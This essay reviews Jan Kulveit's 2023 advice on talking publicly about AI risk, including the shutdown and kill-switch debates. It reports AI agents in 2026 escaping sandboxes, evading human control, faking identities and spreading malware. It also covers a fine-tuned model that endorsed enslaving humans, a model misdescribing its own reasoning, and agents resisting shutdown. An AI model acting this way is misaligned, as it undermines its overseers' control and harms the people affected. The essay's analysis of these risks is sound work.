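# Jan Kulveit's 2023 advice on talking publicly about AI risk

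## Kulveit's post and the Czech interviews behind it

*Talking publicly about AI risk* (2023) is a short post in which the Czech AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit gives advice on explaining the dangers of advanced AI to people outside the field. It appeared on 21 April 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion about AI safety takes place, and three days later on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion board of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The advice comes from about a year of interviews in Czech newspapers, radio, television and podcasts. Kulveit calls the post an "off-the-cuff list of notes and suggestions". It has a handful of headings with a few paragraphs under each, and includes translated excerpts from the interviews that illustrate the advice.

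AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI systems take control of the future away from people or kill them. Many researchers who worry about it work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Talking about AI risk in public is a separate skill. A speaker can open with extinction, with a program that escapes from a laboratory, or with people slowly losing their say over events, and each opening leaves the listener with a different idea of what is wrong and what would help. Choosing which aspect of a subject to put first, and in what words, is usually called framing. Most of Kulveit's post is about framing, though the word does not appear in it.

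### A physicist known from the pandemic

Kulveit came to AI from physics. Kulveit's LessWrong profile lists phase transitions, network science and complex systems as earlier research subjects. All of these involve systems whose behaviour is hard to predict from their parts, as when water freezes. Kulveit earned a doctorate at Charles University in Prague, then held a research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. According to the *Jan Kulveit* page from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, Kulveit later co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) group and now studies systems made up of both humans and AIs. The group is based at Charles University's Centre for Theoretical Studies.

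The Czech public knew Kulveit as an expert on covid before any of the AI interviews. Kulveit co-founded Epidemic Forecasting and advised the World Health Organization, the EU's disease control agency and the Czech government. Early in the pandemic, Kulveit and Steiner (2020) wrote a policy study for a Czech audience, with a Czech title warning that covid testing could do more harm than good. iROZHLAS, the news site of Czech public radio, reported Kulveit's estimate that the delta variant might raise the herd immunity threshold to as much as 90 percent of the population. It also reported that Kulveit and other experts attacked an incoming government's plan to tie restrictions to the number of patients in intensive care.

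The reason for that attack appears in Radio Prague International's *Expert*, an interview about the omicron variant that Kulveit gave for MeSES, an independent group of Czech experts. Omicron cases were doubling every two to three days, and each case was confirmed only some time after infection. If cases double every two and a half days, a ten-day delay hides a sixteenfold rise. A government that waits until hospitals are full therefore acts, in Kulveit's words, "really, really late". When the interviewer asked for the most likely course of the epidemic, Kulveit hesitated to pick one because several were reasonably likely, and offered a median, with half the scenarios better and half worse.

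Kulveit has since drawn the parallel with AI openly. *Hrozí, že kvůli AI přestanou státy potřebovat své občany* (2026), a Czech Radio article on a podcast with Kulveit, quotes him comparing early September 2026 to the weeks when infection counts were arriving from Wuhan and Europeans thought nothing similar threatened them. He thought the mood had shifted by October.

### The interviews

Kulveit started talking publicly about AI risk in roughly the spring of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November and GPT-4, a stronger model, in mid-March 2023, so more than half of the year the post draws on came before chatbots were widely discussed. Kulveit mentions mainstream newspapers, public radio, national television and some of the most popular podcasts, but doesn't name them or say how many there were.

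Giving interviews became easier after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Kulveit found that technical journalists "became reasonably informed" and that guests no longer had to argue that powerful AI systems were plausible. AI risk was now firmly inside the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without being dismissed as extreme. A decent fraction of the people Kulveit talked with admitted in private that they were worried too.

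Kulveit calls the experience generally positive, but with the caveat of having refused most interview requests. The post does not give the reasons for refusing. A guest who turns down most invitations, presumably starting with the sensational ones, will meet better journalists than the average guest does. The excerpts in the post were also selected, since they come from interviews that Kulveit was "sort of happy about". Someone who accepts every invitation may not get as good a reception.

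The post links to three of the published pieces, giving their headlines in machine translation without outlets or dates. According to one, people "may not even notice the point" at which AI "cannot be turned off". In another, an expert warns that "the influence of people on decision-making will gradually decrease to zero", or at least that it may. Both match the outcome Kulveit considers likeliest, a loss of control that creeps up on people. The third begins "Compared to artificial intelligence, we can be like chimps" and reports that a scientist considers destruction by AI likelier than nuclear war. It emphasizes destruction, which Kulveit tries to avoid doing in interviews. Editors usually write newspaper headlines, so a guest may choose the metaphor without having any say in the headline.

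### Practising in a small language

Kulveit thinks LessWrong readers had probably not noticed any of this, because it all happened in Czech, a language with more than ten million speakers. Kulveit writes that Czech interviews can do only limited good compared with English ones, but also carry little risk, since "it is very hard for memes and misunderstandings to escape the language bubble". (A meme here is any idea or phrase that spreads because people copy it.) On balance, Kulveit considers the arrangement "great for experiments with open public communication".

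Suppose a speaker tries a new comparison and listeners conclude from it that AI systems hate people. In English, a clip of that could travel around the world, and other researchers would spend months correcting it. In Czech, the harm is mostly limited to those who heard the programme, and the speaker can drop the comparison before the next one. The argument therefore requires mistakes to stay inside the bubble and their lessons to apply outside it. These requirements are in tension because an audience more cut off from the English-language debate is safer to practise on but may be less like the audience the speaker eventually hopes to reach.

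Machine translation had already weakened the language barrier by 2023, and Kulveit could send English readers to Czech articles and expect them to get the gist. Czech speakers were still protected by lack of attention, since an English-speaking journalist could translate a Czech interview in seconds but had no reason to look for one. That protection lasts only while the speaker is obscure abroad. Once a researcher becomes worth attacking, critics can search years of old interviews in any language, and automatic translation rarely makes a clumsy remark sound better. The language barrier therefore probably delays the spread of a mistake rather than preventing it permanently.

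Some Czech messages reach English because a publisher wants them to. Radio Prague International published the omicron interview in English, and CTU (2026), the Czech Technical University in Prague, did the same with an interview the magazine *Hrot* had conducted with the university's new rector, the AI professor Michal Pěchouček. Pěchouček sees the biggest danger in people gradually losing the ability to make decisions, a theme close to Kulveit's own, and is not afraid of the science-fiction story in which machines take over. Both interviews were finished messages, not blunders that spread by accident, so neither counts for much against Kulveit's narrower claim about misunderstandings.

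More ideas pass from English into Czech than the other way, and this is a bigger problem for the idea of Czech as a testing ground. The Czech newspaper column *Neregulovaný vývoj umělé inteligence je hrozba pro lidstvo. Politici přešlapují* (Pehe, 2026) retells the English-language debate almost milestone by milestone: the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more advanced than GPT-4, and the recent book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The wave of worry that Český rozhlas describes in autumn 2026 reportedly began when Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic.

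These articles appeared long after the post, but the open letter came out in March 2023, about a month before it, so Czech audiences could hear the American framings while Kulveit was trying out others. This matters for the one success the post tentatively reports, that debate in Czech media and on Czech social networks was "on average marginally more sensible and more informed" than in English. Kulveit offers this as an impression, without measurements. Even if he was right, the difference could be partly due to other Czech experts, or to the absence of large AI companies and their critics from the Czech debate.

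The wording of Kulveit's Czech message should work well enough in English, since its comparisons use the New York Stock Exchange, chimpanzees and a vice president of Meta, and none of them needs a Czech listener. Kulveit's standing with the audience is harder to reproduce. Many Czechs had heard Kulveit explain an epidemic before they heard Kulveit explain AI, and a Prague academic has no obvious stake in the race between American companies. A newcomer who repeats the same sentences on American television has neither advantage. Kulveit seems to see this, because the post closes by wishing for more English-language speakers, not for reuse of the Czech lines. These speakers would represent various views in the field and preferably have "publicly legible affiliations", such as a university post or a job at a technology company that is not directly in the race.

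One English-language example is encouraging, though it is slight evidence. *Can't we just unplug it?* describes a visit to Britain's Foreign Office, where officials asked whether people could simply unplug a dangerous AI. A Czech interviewer had asked Kulveit nearly the same question. The researcher who answered the officials found them "very receptive". But they had invited the researcher and were eager to learn, and a guest on a morning show can't expect such a willing audience.

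### What Kulveit expects from AI

Kulveit lists eight expectations about AI before giving any advice, because they differ notably from some other views in the field. Four of them are premises. Kulveit expects a continuous takeoff, in which AI abilities grow without a sudden jump but may still grow fast. Kulveit also expects thinking and planning spread across many systems to be more powerful than any single system, which makes a takeover by one AI possible but unlikely. Interactions among many agents therefore matter. The last premise is that the so-called technical problem, getting AI systems to behave as intended, is strongly connected to governance and to the way ideas spread.

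Kulveit derives four more from these: there will be warning shots, there will be "cyborg periods", the world will get weird, and coordination mechanisms matter. The post leaves out the intermediate steps, but most are easy to supply. If abilities grow without a jump, weaker systems will come before overwhelming ones, and some of the weaker ones will provide warning shots by failing in ways that people can see and survive. The same smooth growth implies a period when people working with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone. The term "cyborg period" for this comes from an essay Kulveit had posted two months earlier. And if power lies with many systems and institutions, a good deal depends on whether they can make agreements and keep them.

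Events have borne out the prediction of warning shots. *Máme se připravovat na AI apokalypsu?* (Ferčíková Konečná, 2026) lists incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their laboratory environments, broke into other organisations' systems on the live internet, created false identities and spread malware. By this account, OpenAI's agents had spent three months quietly arranging ways around human control before they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is less certain that warnings lead anyone to act. iROZHLAS quotes Kulveit as saying that AI needs regulation if things are to turn out well, and that he worries the will to regulate will probably arise only after some big disaster. According to the photo caption above Ferčíková Konečná's article, Czech politics, with few exceptions, takes little notice of the threat.

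Kulveit thinks this outlook "may be easier to communicate" than a sudden takeover ("foom" in the field's slang), "although I don't know". He gives no reason, but a plausible one is that listeners to the sudden story must accept at the start that a single program could outgrow every human institution within a short time, and anyone who doubts that will discount everything after it. A speaker telling the gradual story can begin with things listeners already know, such as a stock exchange that nobody could realistically switch off, and extend them a step at a time. The gradual story also includes predictions of signs that listeners can watch for. However, gradual change sounds manageable, so people may conclude that there will be time to correct mistakes as they appear. This is perhaps why Kulveit takes care to say that continuous does not mean slow.

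Kulveit himself held the gradual outlook before he used it to reach an audience. A researcher who expects a sudden takeover would have a harder time explaining that view, and would mislead listeners by presenting the gradual one instead.

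## How Kulveit explains AI risk to a lay audience

In interviews, Kulveit tries to explain things and answer questions rather than argue for a cause. This approach relies on Kulveit's optimistic view that the relevant part of the public can grasp much of AI risk in outline, given enough attention. To make this easier, Kulveit suggests scaling the problem down to a familiar size, not relying on a single story, and starting from comparisons people already use. Kulveit says the metaphors "are rarely original".

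### Known numbers, unknown ideas

One interviewer asked whether we really don't understand these machines well enough, even though we invented them. Kulveit answered that a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots, consists of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers know how a change in one number changes the next, but there are tens of billions of these numbers. Kulveit compared this to the brain. Scientists have some idea of how a neuron works and have maps of networks of thousands of neurons, but this explains little about human thinking "at the level of ideas".

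The interviewer's puzzle is natural, since people who build a bridge normally understand it. Kulveit answers by pointing to listeners' own brains, whose parts are easier to understand than the whole. He also acknowledges early what engineers do know, which leaves an expert in the audience little to correct.

Not knowing how an AI system works does not by itself show that it is dangerous. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing quite how they worked, and patients accepted this because the effects were familiar. To explain the danger, a speaker has to add that tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test, and that a capable system may meet others.

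Michael Simkin, a commenter under the post, disagreed, arguing that designers do know what a network is learning because it approximates whatever pattern its training data contain. Simkin compared them to a photographer, who can't predict the exact colour of every pixel but knows perfectly well what the picture is of. Simkin added that designers can correct a network's weaknesses by supplying more data of the kind they want.

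Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, has since produced evidence for both sides. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models produced particular answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one. So people can find recognisable concepts inside a network, as Simkin's view would suggest. But nobody had designed that way of adding, the model's description of it was wrong, and the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

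An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026, is harder to reconcile with the photograph. They gave GPT-4o extra training on computer code with undisclosed security holes. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes produced statements that AI should enslave humans. The result surprised the researchers, even though they had chosen the extra data themselves. A team at OpenAI later found an internal feature, something like a villainous persona, that drove much of this behaviour, and could reduce the behaviour by suppressing it. This gave researchers a real understanding of the behaviour, but only after it had appeared. Kulveit's answer holds up, although anyone giving it today should add that researchers can now identify some of the concepts inside a network.

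Kulveit made a related point more briefly in the October 2026 podcast. Český rozhlas reports that Kulveit said it had long been untrue that models can do only what people put into them, and mentioned the solution of one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. Listeners can follow this example without picturing a network, but it shows what the models can do and doesn't address how well anyone understands them.

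In *Umělá inteligence nám může skvěle pomoci* (2023), a Charles University interview, the semiotician Josef Šlerka borrows another of Kulveit's explanations to discuss how the output of a system trained only on text can be about the world. People sit in Plato's cave and talk about the shadows on the wall. An alien in the next cave can't see the shadows but hears the talk and learns how to reply. Its sentences may still be about the same shadows. Šlerka credits the image to "Honza Kulveit", using the familiar form of Jan, so he may well have been a friendly listener, but the image was at least simple enough to pass on.

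### Closing the stock exchange

Kulveit often looks for a smaller, easier version of a problem. A good one gives people correct intuitions about the full problem, or has solutions that may carry over to it. In the post, he uses one to answer nearly everyone's question of whether we could just shut such a system down.

Kulveit replied that people could in theory shut down many existing systems, but that closing the New York Stock Exchange, for example, is practically impossible "because there will always be enough people defending it". If a model becomes embedded deeply enough in human activity, people could lose control of it too.

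The comparison with AI rests on people's stake in the system. Brokers, listed companies and pension funds would all fight a closure of the stock market for their own ordinary reasons, without conspiring. A firm that has rebuilt its work around an AI system is in the same position. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns businesses that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that they need a plan for one. The argument doesn't require the AI to scheme, so it can persuade listeners who find that idea silly. Kulveit later helped to lead a study of the same process across whole societies, which The Decoder's *Study warns* describes as a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

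Kulveit's claim about the exchange is false if taken literally, so his point must be about closing it permanently against the wishes of those who depend on it. The exchange closes every evening and weekend. It also stayed shut for most of a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for two days during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and for more than four months after the First World War broke out.

The temporary closures deserve more attention than the interview gave them, because a few days' pause might be all that engineers need to repair a faulty AI system. American exchanges have also had automatic halts since the crash of 1987. A 7 percent fall in the main share index stops trading for fifteen minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends it for the day. Traders accept this partly because the exchanges set the rules before anyone knew who would lose by them. A bill that US representatives Ted Lieu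 and Nathaniel Moran introduced in 2026 takes a similar approach. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian explainer, *«Аварійний вимикач» на базі штучного інтелекту може бути не таким простим*, that the bill would require developers of some advanced systems to keep the ability to turn them off, and would allow for slowing or restricting a harmful model before stopping it altogether. The exchange may therefore be a better small-scale example than Kulveit's answer suggests, since it comes with a partial solution.

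The comparison also fails because an exchange has only people to defend it, whereas an AI agent might copy itself elsewhere or persuade its operators not to shut it down. But competition works much the same way in both cases. When the exchange closed in 1914, brokers began trading in the street behind it, and users of a model that is shut down can move to a rival. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, under a headline that warns of superintelligences built in the US.

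By then, governments also faced the interviewer's question. President Trump's answer, quoted in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026), was that we "always have something to stop them". In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined one option, cutting the electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do it both quickly and lawfully. They thought cutting power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. Even then, the agent's physical location could be hard to find, and a company that refused to act would probably force the government into court. Backup generators are another obstacle. In two recent events, data centres kept running after losing their connection to the grid.

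Kulveit's answer leaves all of this out, which is probably right for a radio interview, because listeners who hear about backup generators will start thinking about how to deal with them.

### The chimpanzee and the dart

Kulveit prefers not to rest the case on one scenario. An interviewer asked how to imagine the threat from AI, adding that it presumably wouldn't be shooting robots. Kulveit agreed about the robots and said that humans came to dominate the planet through intelligence and the ability to cooperate in large groups and share ideas. At some point, things began to happen that a chimpanzee or a mammoth no longer understood. People can now tame or kill a chimpanzee in a huge number of ways, and the animal "doesn't understand what happens when the tranquilliser injection hits".

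Kulveit then sketched two possibilities. In a sudden takeover, everyone might die at once without knowing why. In a gradual loss of control, which Kulveit considers more likely, people no longer understand what is going on, or they live contentedly with a false picture of the world and decide nothing. Kulveit warned that describing any such scenario in detail would lead the interviewer to explain how to prevent it, and the two of them would be talking "like two chimpanzees" about the few dangers they could imagine.

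LeCun reacted in much this way to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he calls such incidents "totally preventable" and blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments used for testing. He may be right about every leak, but someone who thinks like Kulveit would reply that sealing the known leaks does nothing about the next one. Yet aviation also became safe by repairing one fault after another, and this approach works as long as people survive each failure and learn from it. The real disagreement is whether AI failures will stay survivable, which the chimpanzee analogy can't settle.

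Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, used a similar comparison in Prague in October 2026. Impuls' *Člověk může být jako kuře. Nepochopí, proč jej AI usmrtí, varuje expert* (2026) reports that he likened the gap between AI and people to the gap between a person and a chicken, which need not understand why the person kills it. Kulveit's chimpanzee doesn't understand how people overpower it, which is a narrower point and easier to defend. If a speaker mentions reasons for killing, listeners will ask what reason an AI would have, and the headline about Harari's talk was about killing.

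Critics can object that both comparisons anthropomorphize AI, or more exactly that they treat software like an animal. Simkin advised Kulveit to drop the parallels with living things and look at the mathematics. A chess engine far stronger than any human doesn't start to prefer amusing moves, because its training rewarded only winning. Evolution didn't shape humans to serve chimpanzees, but people train language models to give the answers that human raters prefer, so on Simkin's account even a superhuman model will go on serving some human group.

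The Algorithmic Bridge's *Want to Ensure AI Never Threatens Humanity?* makes a related argument about monkeys. Humans didn't evolve to be good to weaker creatures, and their drives eventually clash with those of others, but engineers could in principle build a machine that wants to stay under control. Český rozhlas' *Máme AI agenty pod kontrolou?* (2026) is blunter. Its headline calls the agents "ones and zeros" whose goal is to carry out their assignment. The commentator Patrick Zandl blamed the Hugging Face break-in mainly on human error in the instructions.

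These critics are right that the chimpanzee comparison is incomplete. It shows that a more capable party can have means the weaker one can't foresee, but a speaker has to explain separately why the more capable party would use them. An agent doesn't need animal motives to do damage. It could break into another company's servers while simply carrying out its assignment, without hating or wanting anything in the human sense. So "ones and zeros" may be a fair description of the machine, but it isn't a good reason to feel safe.

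Simkin's stronger claim, that mathematical theorems guarantee aligned behaviour, is mistaken. Winning is the whole goal in chess, and a program can check the board to see whether it has won, but the approval of human raters is only a rough stand-in for what is good for people. The known theorems about training describe how well a network will fit its objective, usually under assumptions that large models don't meet. None of them guarantees how a model will behave in situations unlike its training.

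An unspecified threat is also hard to test. If a listener refutes one story and the speaker replies that there are countless others beyond human imagination, no refutation can count. A similar argument would justify fear of almost any new technology. Kulveit's version avoids this problem only if it comes with predictions about a class of events. Nobody can say which move a grandmaster will use to beat a beginner, but anyone can predict that the beginner will lose and check this over a hundred games. The equivalent prediction for AI might be that capable agents will keep finding ways around barriers that their designers thought secure. Researchers can test that, and the escapes of 2026 support it, though they provide little evidence about whether anyone could still stop a much stronger system.

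### Whose map?

Kulveit uses the word "map" for a familiar thing that a person uses as a model of AI. The public often pictures AI as "a human, but running on a computer", and can easily imagine an automated corporation the size of Google. Many people who build machine learning systems instead think of the models they train every day, which are "small and sort of dumb". A good understanding of AI risk requires several maps, but Kulveit thinks the public can reach a basic understanding with the maps it already has.

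This saves a speaker a lot of explaining. Someone who imagines AI as a human on a computer already expects it to have plans and goals, and mainly needs to drop the assumption that it has a single body and human feelings. Comparing AI to a corporation helps with this, because a corporation can pursue a goal that none of its employees would have chosen, without any one person being to blame. The comparison also misleads, because a corporation consists of people who can refuse an order or leak a document. A practitioner's mental model is accurate about how training works, but experience with small models is a poor guide to what large ones will do.

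Kulveit also uses maps to explain why experts disagree and how a layperson might decide whom to trust. The example is Yann LeCun, a machine learning pioneer who was a vice president of Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2023. According to Kulveit, LeCun argued that the problem was smaller than people feared because humanity already manages intelligent systems when it raises children and regulates corporations. Kulveit answers that taking the comparison with children seriously means believing we can raise "alien children", and that hearing this from a vice president of Meta inspires "more dread than optimism". Kulveit wants to show that LeCun's confidence comes less from machine learning than from analogies with things readers can evaluate for themselves.

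Readers can't check a claim about network design, but they know something about how reliably parents and regulators succeed. A critic in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* used similar everyday knowledge to challenge the view that morals keep people in line and laws do the same for governments, pointing to how many people hurt others and how many governments have awful laws.

This probably no longer counts as explaining. Kulveit also told the interviewer that Facebook had one of the worst reputations among the big companies for its approach to safety. That may help a layperson decide whom to trust, but it has no bearing on whether raising children is a good model for training AI, and "dread" is an appeal to feeling. Unlike the remark about alien children, which gives a reason, the remark about Meta works mostly by association. It is also out of date, since LeCun has left Meta and runs his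 own company, AMI Labs. Chimpanzees and stock exchanges are analogies too, so a listener who learns to ask what LeCun's confidence is based on should ask the same about Kulveit's worry.

Besides making analogies, LeCun had already proposed a design for a future AI system that would choose its actions by predicting their consequences and weighing them against objectives, some of them built in by its designers. He described the design as "controllable and steerable". Byrnes (2023) examined it in detail in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence"* and concluded that it left the technical problem of alignment unsolved. LeCun also thought much of the debate was premature. He wrote that people are "discussing the sex of angels" until somebody has a "semi credible design" (*Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*).

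In Seoul in October 2026, Yann LeCun still dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, and that it doesn't understand the physical world well enough. He added that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

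LeCun is not alone among senior researchers. Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, tells Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". Jordan studies AI as a matter of markets and society, so his map is economic. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, are deeply worried. Expertise in machine learning doesn't settle the question, which supports Kulveit's use of maps even if the jab at Meta was unfair.

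In Seoul, LeCun ruled out a takeover mainly because he thinks AI advances gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule over people. He is counting on engineers to fix faults as they appear. Kulveit also expects gradual progress, but he fears that people will meanwhile hand over one decision after another to AI.

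## Why Kulveit speaks of losing control and not of doom

Kulveit's post advises against "summoning the doom memeplex into public consciousness". A memeplex is a set of ideas that spread together and reinforce one another, as the doctrines of a religion do. This one centres on the belief that AI will soon kill everyone. Kulveit contrasts this advice with the approach of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who in Kulveit's view was putting great effort into spreading those ideas. Kulveit's reasons all concern what happens to people, and to AI development, once many people hold the belief, so they could apply even if it were true.

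### Fear that keeps itself going

Kulveit doubts that the doom memeplex helps anyone solve the alignment problem, and broadly agrees with Valentine, another LessWrong writer, that people in mental pain and terror can't see the problem clearly enough. This is plausible for a researcher who has to spend years on a hard technical question, but less convincing for a radio audience, since few listeners will work on alignment. They can vote or write to a politician, and some fear may help with that. Kulveit doesn't cite any experiments on how frightened audiences behave, and only experiments could settle that question.

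Kulveit also warns that memeplexes, sets of ideas that spread together, are "much easier to summon than control". Listeners choose which parts of an interview to repeat, so an expert who mentions a small chance of extinction may find a month later that people are saying scientists predict it. One LessWrong commenter was reminded of covid, when hardly anyone foresaw how the public argument would develop.

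Kulveit then writes that memeplexes, like some AIs, have "convergent instrumental goals and self-interests". In alignment research, convergent instrumental goals are aims such as survival and gaining resources, which are useful whatever else a system is trying to do. Ideas don't want anything, so this is shorthand for selection, as when biologists call a gene selfish. In a group formed around the belief in doom, a member whose p(doom) (their estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe) is 95 percent attracts attention and respect. A member who thinks a solution looks promising gives the others a reason to leave. The group therefore hears more from the first kind of member, even if everyone in it is sincere. This is what Kulveit means by saying that the doom memeplex rewards high p(doom) and has no interest in recognising solutions.

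But a group with sound judgement could look the same. If alignment is unsolved, its members are right to reject one proposed solution after another. To tell the difference, someone would have to check whether worried people lower their estimates after good news as readily as they raise them after bad news, and Kulveit reports no such check. People who feared the hole in the ozone layer still recognised a remedy when governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, though scientists could at least measure ozone. The selection argument also applies to optimists, since a low p(doom) is more comfortable for people who are paid to build AI.

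### Does fear feed the race?

Kulveit's last charge is that the doom memeplex has "to some extent, a symbiotic relationship" with the race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Asked to explain by a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kulveit said the influence runs both ways. ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably spread worry about doom more than all earlier outreach on AI safety did. In turn, people convinced that somebody will soon build an overwhelmingly powerful AI may decide that careful people should build it first. Kulveit gave the example of Elon Musk, whose safety concerns led to the founding of OpenAI. Kulveit thought this likely advanced AGI more than all earlier advocacy by enthusiasts, but added that this was only one perspective, and not necessarily the most useful one.

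*The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* (2023), a LessWrong post from the same spring, collects seven pieces of evidence for this line of Kulveit's. The title refers to a parasite that breeds in cats and makes infected mice less afraid of them, which helps it get back into a cat. The most direct evidence is a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Yudkowsky had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Another piece of evidence is that Yudkowsky had written about doom for a long time but got an article in *Time* and a TED talk only after AI had advanced significantly. Other items describe what might happen, such as an investor hearing about doom and seeing a huge opportunity. The author was confident of the individual facts but less sure that they added up to a true or useful account.

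The evidence shows that fear of AI helped create at least one major AI company, but not that powerful AI arrived sooner as a result. DeepMind was already working towards AGI when OpenAI started, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One commenter therefore doubted that OpenAI's work had been pivotal, and several thought that profit had since become a much stronger motive than anything doomers might say. Yudkowsky's late fame also has a simpler explanation, since people pay more attention to warnings about a technology once it works.

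Another commenter asked what anyone was supposed to do instead. If people respond to a warning by building faster, silence won't stop them either, and nobody will have been warned. Kulveit isn't recommending silence, but the race argument is also a problem for his alternative, which is to warn of a gradual loss of control. An investor who hears that AI will take over most of the economy has at least as much reason to buy in as one who hears that it may kill everybody. The gradual story does weaken one motive for racing, because if no single system is likely to take over, it matters less who builds the first one.

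A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted the claim for a different reason. The reader argued that talk of doom might at first draw more people into building AI, but would probably draw many more into safety work and demands for a slowdown, which could lead to laws. Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested this argument and showed that frightening language can move the public debate quickly. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reportedly set off the latest wave of worry. *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo* (Halušková) reports that he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Osamostatní se AI nebo dojde k jejímu splynutí s lidskou inteligencí?* (Pehe, 2026) describes the heated debate that followed warnings of this kind, in which some politicians and experts called for rapid regulation.

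It is harder to say whether it slowed anything down. Two months later, Pehe (2026) wrote in *Moderní technologie se stále více vymykají kontrole. Nikdo k nim nemá šém* that politicians were playing down the predictions because the leaders of the great powers put success in the technology race first. Warnings from the companies themselves also met suspicion. In Český rozhlas' *Zpomalíme tempo vývoje AI modelů?* (2026), the Czech science editor Petr Koubský says the risks are clear but thinks stock-market plans motivated Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei's call to slow the improvement of models. If Koubský is right, Kulveit has a point about symbiosis, because warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power.

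### The herd and the farmer

Kulveit suggests saying that people lose control over the future, rather than "your kids will die". An unnamed colleague of his compares this loss of control to the position of a herd of cows whose fate the farmer determines. Kulveit grants that what might happen to such a herd is an interesting question, but he thinks it distracts from the important thing, which is to avoid becoming the herd.

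Listeners who hear that AI will kill everyone tend to ask why it would bother, or suggest that it might keep people around because it likes them. Raemon, a commenter on the post, liked the comparison to a herd of cows because it avoids the second idea. Whether the farmer is kind matters a great deal to the cows, but they have no say either way.

The claim about control is also easier to defend. If AI killed everyone, people would also have lost control, so loss of control is at least as likely as extinction by AI. The commenter redbird preferred this framing and found it more honest, because they had a fairly low p(doom) but saw a substantial chance of disempowerment, but the same words would be a euphemism from a speaker who expects extinction.

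The comparison to cows has faults. Most people know how a cow's life ends, so a listener may think of the slaughterhouse, and so of doom again. Farmers also keep cows because cows are useful to them, while an economy run by AI might have no use for people, so working horses may be a closer comparison. Nobody was hostile to horses, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than twenty million around 1915 to about three million by 1960, after tractors and cars took over their work.

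### Listeners who wouldn't mind

When redbird talked about disempowerment, many people already felt powerless. They knew that some humans had power, but didn't count themselves among them. Many were indifferent to the prospect of the "Davos types" losing control of the future, or even took a perverse satisfaction in it. redbird suspected that a hopeful story about people gaining power would work much better, but didn't know how to write one.

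Michael Simkin, who had also criticised the chimpanzee comparison, would "gladly give up" control to an AI system if its makers could guarantee that it looked after human well-being better than any person could. Simkin argued that citizens are already a herd under today's politicians, and that people are still dying of hunger, disease and road accidents that better decisions could prevent. A commenter called Dem_ replied that narrower AI could already solve some of these problems, and that the others persist because people fail to carry out known solutions. Dem_ thought neither kind of problem justified building something much more intelligent than humans.

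A more direct answer to Simkin is that handing over a decision differs from losing control of it. A chess player who follows an engine's advice can close the program, and voters can remove a government, though slowly. Simkin's bargain is attractive only while somebody can notice that the system has gone wrong and take the decisions back, and Kulveit fears that people will lose this ability. Simkin conceded that people could lose control without noticing and that this might become a problem in the long run.

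### Gradual disempowerment

The best answer to redbird's difficulty came two years later in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well because people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without human work and thought. The second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. On this account, people who feel powerless still have some power, which AI could take away.

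In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent of output. Firms make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because firms need their work. If AI does the work instead, firms have less reason to make what people want. Firms that insist on close human oversight will lose to competitors that don't, so this change can happen without anyone intending harm. The early stages may feel pleasant. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

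Their account of culture uses the same evolutionary reasoning as the argument about the doom memeplex. Ideas compete to spread, and some spread by exploiting people rather than helping them. Until now the harm has been limited, because ideas that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI systems that create ideas and pass them to one another would remove that limit.

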